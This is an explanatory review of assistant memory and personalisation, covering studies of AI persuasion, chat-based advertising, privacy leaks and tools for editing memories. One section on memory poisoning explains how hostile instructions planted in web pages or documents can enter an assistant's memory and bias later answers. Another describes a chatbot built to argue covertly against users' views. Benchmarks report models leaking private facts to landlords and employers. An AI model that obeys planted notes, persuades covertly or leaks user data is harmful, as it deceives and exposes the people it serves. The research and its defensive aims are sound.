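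A large total persuasive effect shows little about how much personalisation contributes. Few studies had measured that contribution by the end of 2025, when *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages.

### Experiments with and without a profile

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people each debate another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with debates against a person without this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when GPT-4 had it. They were 22% higher when GPT-4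 did not, a difference small enough to be chance. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive with the same information.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The estimated gain from personalisation is 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% loss to a 128% gain, so we can't tell from the study whether the information helped GPT-4.

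Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, give a much more precise answer. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments:

- adding the participant's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, to the prompt
- training the model on conversations that included such personal data
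- using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person

On average, personalisation moved opinion by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personalisation had roughly the same effect as one or two extra claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

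A company's AI could be very persuasive without a profile of the user. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

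The evidence against a large personalisation effect has a gap, because a persuader would learn much less from survey answers than from months of conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a real memory system. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. One group's chatbot had summaries of their previous conversations, another group's had a summary of an intake survey, and a third group's had no personal information.

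Akbulut and colleagues found that giving a chatbot memory did not make people feel closer to it or accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. In exploratory analyses, people whose chatbot had memory accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often, and the amount they disclosed grew faster over the five days of the study. These differences may be chance, because the researchers looked at many outcomes. The chatbot also wasn't trying to persuade anyone. But if memory does lead people to disclose more, it gives a later persuader more information to use.

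### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether subtler persuasion would work. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four ordinary weeks, some participants received a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. This version could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

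The covert version moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The true effect of the covert version could be zero, given the uncertainty in that estimate, although a more sensitive three-question measure did show a small shift.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage one. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even after adjusting for who had received an argument, the effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

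This study used real user data. The researchers asked participants who already used AI to bring a document from their usual assistant describing their preferences and instructions, then added it to the chatbot's prompt. But they did this in every group, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the profiles. Of these studies, only Akbulut and colleagues' tested a chatbot both with and without memory of users' own conversations. Salvi and colleagues and the 2025 Hackenburg study used information collected in surveys.

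The small covert effect is reassuring about politics but probably less so about shopping. Few people give a chatbot reason to bring up basic income, but a request to "book dinner for Friday" already invites it to recommend a restaurant. The assistant can then steer the user without changing their mind, by listing one restaurant above another when the user may have no opinion about either.

### Advertising based on chats and memory

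OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads appear below answers for adults on the Free and Go plans. If ad personalisation is on, ChatGPT can use past chats and memory to choose them (OpenAI, *Ads in ChatGPT*). It can also use the current conversation, including its own personalised replies. Advertisers receive only overall figures such as views and clicks, so a restaurant could reach people who like quiet dinners without learning who they are.

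OpenAI rules out political ads, ads near conversations about health or politics, and any influence of ads on ChatGPT's answers. Users can turn off personalised ads, or keep them but stop past chats and memory from shaping them. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version that personalises ads only after users opt in.

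At launch, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant ad first. Its help page now says that advertisers' bids also count. Keeping ads separate from answers still protects users from paid recommendations in them, but money can help decide which of several suitable ads users see.

Google's position on using personal data for ads depends on the product. As of 26 October 2026, Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if that changes. But *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that Google changed its privacy policy that month so that information from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts could influence ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reports that this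 applies to users who have switched on Personal Intelligence.

Fast Company Middle East explains that, under the change, if the AI needs a user's emails to answer a question, its response could become part of the record Google uses to target ads. A request for restaurants near "my hotel" might therefore turn a private booking into advertising data. The change does not mean Google scans whole inboxes to build advertising profiles, according to the article.

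Google may also bring ads to Gemini itself. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported in December that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had advertised for an engineering director to develop them. The listing describes using context from several messages to match users with ads, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026). It shows what Google is planning but doesn't change the current policy.

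Meta has gone furthest. Since 16 December 2025, it has used conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise ads and other content on its platforms in most regions. For example, someone who chats about hiking may see ads for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). Meta says it does not show ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It does not state the same exclusion for posts and videos, which are also personalised. According to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025), users can adjust their ad preferences but cannot opt out of this use of their conversations.

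### Content that outsiders plant in memory

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an assistant's memory so that it affects later conversations. The risk arises because assistants read a lot of text their users didn't write, such as web pages, shared documents and emails. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that attackers have an incentive to manipulate stored information once it can influence what a system does later, for example by putting a malicious instruction in a document or web page. If the system saves something from such a source, the note may look just like one based on the user's own words.

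A deceptive web page normally affects only the conversation in which the assistant reads it. A planted note can affect every later conversation where the assistant uses it. Let $d$ be the chance that the user notices something wrong each time the note affects an answer. If these chances are independent, the average number of affected answers up to and including the one the user notices is

$$\frac{1}{d}.$$

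That is ten answers at a 10% chance and 50 at 2%. By then, the user may have forgotten the page, or deleted the chat in which the assistant read it, leaving the note in place. A synthesised memory could be especially hard to repair, because the system may have merged the planted claim with true ones.

Users may well miss subtle changes. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people exposed to eight weeks of covert argument rated the chatbot only 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale of how much it seemed to be trying to persuade them. A planted note that made an assistant occasionally favour one shop might be no more obvious.

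Even a user who finds a false note may not be able to tell whether anyone planted it. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a memory system that wrongly concludes the user is no longer allergic. An attacker could want the same false note, but here an ordinary request produced it. It is also hard to know how often poisoning happens, since a successful case can look like a routine mistake.

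One defence is to record where each note came from and require the user's approval before saving anything based on outside text. This would be less tiresome than asking about every memory, but users would still have to approve useful facts from sources such as hotel bookings.

Another defence is to check a note before acting on it. Chen and colleagues' ledger, which recorded whether the user had accepted an arrangement, was designed to handle ignored proposals, not attacks. A similar check could still stop a planted note from authorising a payment. It would be less effective against a note that only biases recommendations, because an assistant doesn't need permission to recommend a restaurant.

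Users can also take some precautions. OpenAI says temporary chats do not create or update memories, so they are a safer place to open an unfamiliar document, but the user has to choose one before the conversation starts. Google advises people to supervise Gemini's browsing and tasks closely, and warns that it does not monitor or secure data from custom third-party apps. Close supervision is reasonable for a purchase, but it takes up some of the time that delegating the task was meant to save.

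### Who benefits, who can tell and who can stop it

| | Covert persuasion by the company | Personalised advertising | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The company or a paying client | The company, the advertiser and sometimes the user | The outsider |
| Who can detect it | Company staff, and auditors with suitable test accounts | Users can see a labelled ad, but not everything that led to it | The company, if it tracks sources, or a user who finds the note |
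| Who can stop it | The company or a regulator | The company, a regulator and, on some services, the user | The company, or the user by deleting the note and its source |

Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts and watching for changes in its answers. This should work when the company gives every user the same slant. It would work less well if the slant depended on each user's profile, because an auditor's new account would have no history to trigger it. Different answers for different users also aren't suspicious in themselves, since personalisation is meant to produce them.

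An auditor would therefore need pairs of test accounts with nearly identical histories. If one account in each pair mentioned money worries, and those accounts received many more recommendations for expensive loans, that would be good evidence that the assistant responds to the worry. It would not settle whether the company intended this, and some users with money worries do want information about loans. Company records could help establish intent, but an outside auditor may not have access to them.

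Companies have an interest in preventing memory poisoning, which makes their product worse and benefits somebody else. They have less interest in finding their own covert influence, because they may profit from it. That influence still carries some commercial risk, since Velez and colleagues' participants were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot that argued with them covertly. A user who finds a planted note can delete it, but if the company has told the assistant to favour a restaurant chain, deleting the whole profile would make the recommendation less personal without removing the instruction.

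## What memory reveals, and to whom

An assistant can harm its user by passing accurate information to someone who shouldn't have it, even when nobody is trying to steer the user. For example, a user with coeliac disease might mention it while planning a dinner. The assistant may later draw on the same memory to write to the restaurant and to email the user's manager about moving Friday's meeting. The restaurant needs to know that one guest can't eat gluten, but the manager has no need to know about the disease.

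### Contextual integrity

Secrecy doesn't explain the difference between those messages, because the user was happy for the restaurant to know. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that people keep their privacy when information flows by the norms of the setting in which they shared it. The theory describes a flow by five features, and changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable:

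| Feature | Dinner booking | Email to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The user | The user |
| Who sends it | The assistant, for the user | The assistant, for the user |
| Who receives it | The restaurant | The manager |
| What it is | Can't eat gluten | Has coeliac disease |
| On what terms it moves | To prepare one meal | None that the user agreed to |

When a user mentions a disease to get help with one dinner, a system with memory can use that information in every later conversation, for purposes the user hadn't thought of.

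*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to interpret interviews with 12 disabled American adults about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT. Participants often described a need instead of naming a condition. One had told ChatGPT about their wheelchair to get suggestions for accessible outings, but had never told it their diagnosis. Participants named a diagnosis mainly when they had medical questions or expected that the name would give the assistant a lot of information at once.

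They also differed in whom they saw as receiving the information. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, mostly because it wouldn't judge them. Three thought more about the company storing the data, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

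Seven participants welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining themselves again. But information also turned up where it didn't belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant recorded a client's details as the participant's own. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common such mistakes are, but they show that users may object to information moving from one context to another even when no other person sees it.

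### From chats into a lasting profile

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, measured how much health information people give ChatGPT and what reaches its memory. They analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their histories in February 2026. The language model Llama 3.3 70B labelled 21.31% of the conversations as containing personal health data. It rated 3.62% as high or extreme risk, generally because the user named a hospital or doctor, gave a patient number or disclosed a stigmatised condition such as HIV.

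Much of the information in the 21.31% is fairly mild. In about 40% of the health conversations, the main disclosure was the user's age, gender or occupation, given as background to a question. Diet, exercise and sleep accounted for another quarter, and symptoms for 16%. The researchers told the model to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom, drug or lab result was describing themselves unless they said otherwise, so it probably counted some questions from students and relatives as disclosures. Two researchers checked 200 cases and agreed with 94% of the labels.

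ChatGPT had made 7,051 memory updates for 766 of these users, who had asked for only 4.64% of those updates. That is close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues found in their mostly European and American sample. The newer figure is better evidence, because Zaman and Hoque searched for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English, and allowed for spelling mistakes.

It is less clear how much of this memory concerns health. The paper reports health disclosures in 41.11% of the updates, which would make health about twice as common in memory as in conversation. But 81.69% of the updates received the lowest risk score, which under the labelling instructions means that the text contains no personal health data. At least 1,600 updates must therefore have been labelled both as health disclosures and as containing no personal health data. If the risk scores are right, about 18% of memory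 updates contained health data, slightly less than the share of conversations.

Zaman and Hoque's figures don't support their claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk details. High and extreme risks made up 3.63% of memory updates, almost exactly the same share as in conversations. Symptoms made up 4% of the health disclosures in memory, compared with 16% in conversations. ChatGPT does not seem to have favored the most sensitive details, but it didn't filter them out either.

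Memory does change how long a detail lasts. One note reads "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever", followed by shortness of breath. Like the earlier note about loneliness, it has no end date, so an assistant reading it months later could reasonably treat the user as chronically ill. Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turns temporary symptoms into permanent diagnoses this way. They support the claim with examples, altered to protect the users, but did not count how often it happens. The note also still describes the cough as a symptom, so it shows that memory can drop the date of a complaint but not that it turns the complaint into a diagnosis.

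A single note can also combine details that identify someone. One note lists a farmer's age, rural location and attendance at a rehabilitation programme for severe depression. OpenAI can already link an account to its holder, so combining these details adds the most risk when the note reaches someone else, through a data leak, a shared device or a message the assistant writes.

### From the profile into messages to other people

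Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether models leave private facts out of such messages. Their benchmark works as follows:

1. A language model invents ten people, with an average of 147 facts each about matters such as their health, money, relationships and legal troubles.
2. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord.
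3. GPT-5 judges which facts each task requires and which would be inappropriate, answering as three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. The researchers keep only the labels on which all three agree. An average task has seven necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones.
4. The model under test receives all the person's memories and writes the message. Another model checks which facts appear in it.

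The main measure is the share of facts that a model ever reveals where it shouldn't. Let $A$ be the set of facts that at least one task should exclude, $T_a$ the tasks that should exclude fact $a$, and $R$ equal to 1 if a message reveals the fact and 0 if not. With $n$ attempts at each task,

$$\text{Violation@}n = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\ \max_{t \in T_a,\; i \le n} R(y_{t,i}, a),$$

where $y_{t,i}$ is the message from attempt $i$ at task $t$. One slip is enough for a fact to count. The researchers also measured how many of the necessary facts the messages included:

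| Model | Facts leaked at least once in five attempts | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 58% |

The 69% for Qwen3-32B is the share of facts that leaked at least once over roughly 230 messages per person, not the share of messages that leaked something. The rate for a single message is far lower, but the total grows as the assistant sends more messages. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6%, or about 14 facts per person, after 40. An assistant that sends one such message a day would reach that total in six weeks.

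Running each task five times raised GPT-5's leak rate from 9.6% to 25.1%. If every fact were equally likely to leak and each attempt were independent, the rate would have been $1 - (1 - 0.096)^5$, or about 40%. The lower rate suggests that some facts leak repeatedly while others stay safe, so a developer might prevent many leaks by finding out what the repeated ones have in common.

Some of the leaks are hard to excuse. A message to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, and a message to an emergency room about symptoms mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus. In other cases, the model chose the right subject but disclosed too much. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of those it did not need.

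No humans judged what was appropriate in the test, although keeping only unanimous labels should limit it to fairly clear cases. The test also gives the model every memory at once, whereas many products select a few. A user who reads a draft before sending it can delete the line about the bonus, so the results matter most for assistants that send messages on their own.

Training can make this problem worse. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, trained several models on two versions of 3,000 office tasks. In one, the assistant decided for itself which emails and files to use, and in the other it asked the user first. Both versions solved the tasks equally well, and neither contained a privacy violation. Models trained on the first version scored 15% lower on average on CIMemories and 70% lower on a test of what agents should share. The scores of models trained to ask first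 changed by less than 1.5%. Rewarding an assistant for asking fewer questions may therefore also teach it to share too much.

Other training reduces the leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) introduced a method called SelfCI, in which a model learns from two versions of itself. One version sees explanations of why the necessary facts belong in a message, and the other sees explanations of why the remaining facts don't. The model in training, $\pi$, minimises

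$$\lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{include}}) + (1-\lambda)\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{omit}}),$$

where $D$ measures how far its next-word probabilities are from a teacher's and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the teachers. The ideal solution gives each word a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{include}}^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{omit}}^{1-\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ at one half, a word that the teachers give probabilities of 40% and 1% gets a weight of $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.01} \approx 0.06$. A word that both give 20% gets 0.20. Either teacher can therefore come close to vetoing a word, which a simple average would not allow.

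On CIMemories, a small Qwen model had leaked about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks. With SelfCI, it leaked less than 5%. On a separate set of test messages, SelfCI raised the share that included everything necessary and nothing inappropriate from 36% to 55%. These are large improvements, but even with SelfCI the model leaked sensitive information in 47% of simulated agent tasks, down from 57%.

A shared assistant can also reveal one person's information to another. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an office assistant at a medical practice that answers one diabetic patient's question using another's records. They repeated the same requests to agents as the agents' memory grew through ordinary use, with no attacker involved. They compared each answer with one written without memory, to separate the effect of memory from the difficulty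 of the request. Violations caused by memory tended to increase as more memory accumulated. To make the effect easier to see, they chose many requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

### From harmless facts to a sensitive conclusion

Blocking sensitive notes, as Claude does by default, should prevent some of these leaks, but it can't catch a sensitive fact that no single note contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another conversation, the user mentions the code of the programme they used to book it. Later, a public directory shows that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. Each item is harmless alone, but together they show where and when the user goes for counselling. If asked for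 a packing list for the appointment, the assistant might then mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of notes. In Dash and colleagues' study, people with saved memories had about 32 each. A program could check 32 notes one at a time, but they form 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. The program would also have to check again whenever a new note arrived, because a later directory entry can change what an old code reveals.

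Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, MemJoin, from 288 invented cases of this kind. Three models first confirmed that no single conversation revealed the secret, and at least two of them had to infer it from the whole history. Six memory systems then processed the conversations in order, and a Qwen model used what they retrieved to carry out an ordinary task. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't require. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers connected the right person with the service, the place and the date.

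The model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when it had the full conversations and none when it had no history. Memory was safer here than the full conversations partly because the systems failed to store or retrieve some of the clues. This protection is fragile, since a better memory system would find more of them. In 1 to 15 cases per system, the model disclosed the secret with memory but not with the full conversations.

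What memory reveals depends on the connections between notes as well as their contents. In 207 cases, MemJoin replaced the names and identifiers that linked different records, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. A synthesised profile may increase disclosures by collecting related facts under one heading, but MemJoin did not test the profiles that ChatGPT or Claude write.

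Combining notes can also produce false conclusions. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, a memory system read two emails, which said that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarised the two amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Neither email contained that figure, and nobody had authorised the promise.

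### How the law treats inferred data

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, whether the person supplied it or a company inferred it. A record that a user said she has coeliac disease and a guess that she probably has it are both personal data. Californian law is more explicit, and Loomba and Leong note that it counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. They add that companies usually keep memory in searchable storage, like an ordinary customer database, which makes it easier to correct or delete than something a model learned in training.

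Under the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of their data, have inaccurate data corrected and, in many circumstances, have it erased. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep data accurate without waiting for a complaint. Whether an inference is accurate depends largely on its wording. If a profile says that a user loves golf and they don't, the entry is wrong. "Often photographed at golf courses, reason unknown" would be accurate and less likely to lead to a bad suggestion.

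Article 9 of the GDPR requires a company to have an additional legal basis before it uses special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Assistants often encounter this kind of data in ordinary requests. A user who asks for a kosher restaurant has not stated their religion, but a profile that records "keeps kosher" comes close to recording it.

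The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists the unintended inference of such data among the new risks of AI agents, in a report that Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO says companies must tell people when a system may use or infer special category data, and warns that explicit consent, a common legal basis, may be difficult to rely on. One reason is that, as in the counselling example, neither the user nor the company could have known when the assistant noted a date that it would later help reveal a health condition.

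The same report criticises keeping information "just because it might be useful in the future", as Wiggin quotes it. That standard is awkward for memory, which exists to keep information for later requests that nobody can specify yet. A company could say that the purpose is personalisation, but the ICO also warns against defining purposes so broadly that they cover open-ended tasks.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gave more practical advice in February 2026. It wants companies to divide an agent's memory by activity and user, and to strictly limit how long they keep it, Freshfields reports. Companies should also be able to find personal data in prompts and other intermediate material, according to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*, because otherwise they can't fully answer a request for access or erasure. Dividing memory by activity is close to contextual integrity in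 practice, since it would keep what a user said about their health out of a letter to their landlord. The European Union's data protection supervisor has also warned that memory lasting across tasks raises the risk of data being kept and used in unexpected ways, Mondaq reports.

These are regulators' interpretations of existing law, and they mainly concern organisations that build or deploy agents. The rights are also limited in practice. A user can ask the assistant's developer to delete a note about a suspended licence, but the landlord will still know about the suspension.

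### What withholding information costs

Developers can reply that an assistant that uses less information will be less useful, and CIMemories offers some support for this. GPT-4o leaked the fewest facts but also left out necessary ones most often. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be more careful about privacy, it leaked fewer facts but also included fewer of the necessary ones. In MemJoin, masking personal details in one system's records ended the disclosures but cut the share of completed tasks from 20% to 5%.

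The loss would also be greater for some people than for others. Taheri and colleagues regard memory as an accessibility feature, not a convenience, for people who type slowly or are tired of explaining their disability. One blind participant who told assistants very little said they could be cautious because they had a sighted spouse and a paid service that describes images. People without those alternatives might have to choose between their privacy and getting help at all.

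This is a good argument against stripping memory of everything sensitive, but a weaker one for letting an assistant use every fact in every message, because it can remember a disease and still leave it out of an email about a meeting. In MemJoin, with the memory system unchanged, a second model that checked answers before release removed every disclosure, and the share of tasks completed rose from 20% to 28%. This somewhat overstates the benefit to expect in practice, because the checker had information about what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to work out. The gain also came mainly from tasks that required leaving out unrelated personal details, and usefulness did not measurably improve on the others.

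Storing less detail can also help. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that summarising an agent's memory substantially reduced how much private information could be extracted from it, while making personalisation slightly worse. The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed did something similar by describing a need and leaving out the diagnosis. "Needs step-free access" is enough to choose a restaurant, and it reveals much less than the name of a disease.

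A diagnosis carries more information, which is why some participants gave one. But the assistant didn't always use it. One participant told an assistant that they had spinal muscular atrophy, expecting it to infer that they couldn't stand. When they asked about a medication, it warned them not to stand up too quickly. A note saying "cannot stand" would have revealed less about them and been harder to misunderstand.

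## How users can see, correct and overrule the profile

To replace the name of a disease in their profile with "cannot stand", a user must be able to find the note, change it and rely on the assistant to use the new version. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has long argued that user models should be scrutable, meaning that users can inspect and change what a system has recorded about them. Users of an assistant need to be able to see what it has stored and what shaped a particular answer, correct or delete a note, and overrule the profile with a new request.

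### Profiles that people can read

Many recommendation systems represent each user as a list of numbers, which may predict choices well but which the user can't interpret. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed using a written summary instead. A program turns the user's ratings, reviews and viewing time into a short text, then ranks films or restaurants using that text. A user who edits the summary should therefore get different recommendations.

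In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos and colleagues (2024) built such a system from people's reviews. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), which repeats the work with open models, gives examples of edits a user could make, such as deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding an interest in horror films. Adding a dislike was harder because reviewers gave four stars out of five on average, so the vast majority of profiles listed only likes and the model had few dislikes to learn from. If a restaurant recommender had the same weakness, a user could write "no seafood" in a readable profile and still get fish restaurants.

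Editing also works reliably only if the model reads the same text as the user. *Memory Sandbox* (2023) describes an experimental interface for GPT-3.5 that divided a conversation into "memory objects" that users could hide, edit, delete or merge. The model received exactly what the user saw. Ramos and colleagues point out that a system relying on a profile alone can't use anything the profile leaves out. Most assistants avoid this limit by storing more information than the summary contains, but then a user who reads the summary hasn't seen everything.

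### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what it has stored | A summary that may omit details | All memories, listed by topic | A summary sorted into categories |
| See what shaped an answer | Sources below the answer, possibly incomplete | Links to past chats it refers to | Ask whether it used past chats |
| Correct or delete a note | Edit the summary, then clear other places | Edit or delete the topic, then any chats | Edit the summary, then clear chats and apps |
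| Get an answer without memory | Choose an unpersonalised temporary chat | Pause memory | Switch personalisation off for one chat |

OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. So a user who finds nothing about their health in the summary can't conclude that ChatGPT won't use such information. Claude's list of topics is better in this respect, because Anthropic says it includes everything Claude remembers.

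Google began rolling out Gemini's Memory summary in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that it covers subjects such as relationships, work and interests, and includes a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge could open it on a free account elsewhere. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found that asking Gemini what it remembers gives inconsistent and sometimes incomplete answers. Ellis had told Gemini in Afrikaans about two cats, and the fact appeared in the summary in English, so even a memory the user asked for may not keep their wording.

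Users have a harder time finding out what shaped an answer. ChatGPT's Sources can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails, and users can mark a source as not relevant. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor. Sources also doesn't show how much each item affected the answer. If ChatGPT recommends a quiet restaurant and lists a chat about noise, it might have recommended the same place without that chat.

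Gemini offers a more direct check. Google says its "Try without personalization" option regenerates an answer without the user's information. If the quiet restaurant disappears, the profile may have been the reason it was recommended. A single comparison is weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same request by chance. The comparison also can't show which note made the difference. Still, a user deciding whether to accept a recommendation may find the alternative answer more useful than a list of sources.

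### Deleting one fact

OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction that ChatGPT should remember. Suppose Stan is a former partner, and the user wants ChatGPT to forget him altogether. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to him but does not delete the information at its source. To remove him completely, the user has to:

1. Delete him from the memory summary.
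2. Delete any saved memories about him.
3. Delete every chat that mentions him, including archived ones.
4. Delete any files about him from the ChatGPT library.
5. Disconnect any app that contains information about him, such as Gmail.

The changes can take time to take effect, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Steps 3 and 5 also remove much more than the mentions of Stan. A chat that mentions him may contain a useful travel plan, and disconnecting Gmail prevents ChatGPT from finding hotel bookings. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on erasing what language models remember about users, criticises this kind of deletion because people may want to remove some messages and keep others. In one of its examples, a user asks ChatGPT to forget a fact they shared, but the information persists.

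A user is less likely to remove a fact completely if it is stored in more places. If it is in $k$ places and the user has a chance $f$ of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of removing every copy is $f^k$. With a 90% chance for each place, that is 59% for five places and 35% for ten. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

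Deleting a fact from Claude takes fewer steps, but the user still has to delete the memory and the chat separately. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats as well as its memory, so it could find Stan in an old conversation even after the user has deleted the note about him. Google says Gemini users must delete the chats containing the information and disconnect the app it came from, or Gemini might find it again. Deleting a photo or an email may not affect Gemini's answers until days later. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, though it disconnects the chat from the user's account.

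Ellis tried deleting a single fact by typing "Remove the fact that I have two cats" in the Memory summary. Gemini could then no longer give the number of cats, but it kept a record that Ellis had changed something about cats. If the deleted fact were a pregnancy or an illness, a similar record could reveal nearly as much as the original note.

### When the request and the profile disagree

Deleting a note is the wrong remedy when it is accurate but doesn't suit the occasion. A user who normally likes quiet restaurants and wants a lively one on Friday should only have to ask for it. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page on memory states a rule that the current request takes priority. A reasonable rule would settle each detail separately, using the first of these sources that covers it:

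1. the current request
2. custom instructions
3. memories of what the user said
4. inferred preferences
5. general assumptions about people

If a user asks for "somewhere lively on Friday", the assistant should set aside the stored preference "prefers quiet restaurants" for that day. It should still follow any custom instruction to choose vegetarian food, and it might use an inferred preference to pick a place near the office. It also shouldn't conclude from one lively evening that the user's taste has changed.

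This order is unreliable when a source is out of date. A user may have written "I'm vegetarian" in their custom instructions two years ago and mentioned last month that they eat fish again. Custom instructions rank higher because the user wrote them as standing guidance, but the remark is newer. Neither fact is enough to decide which to follow, so the assistant should point out the conflict, especially since the user may have forgotten what the instructions contain.

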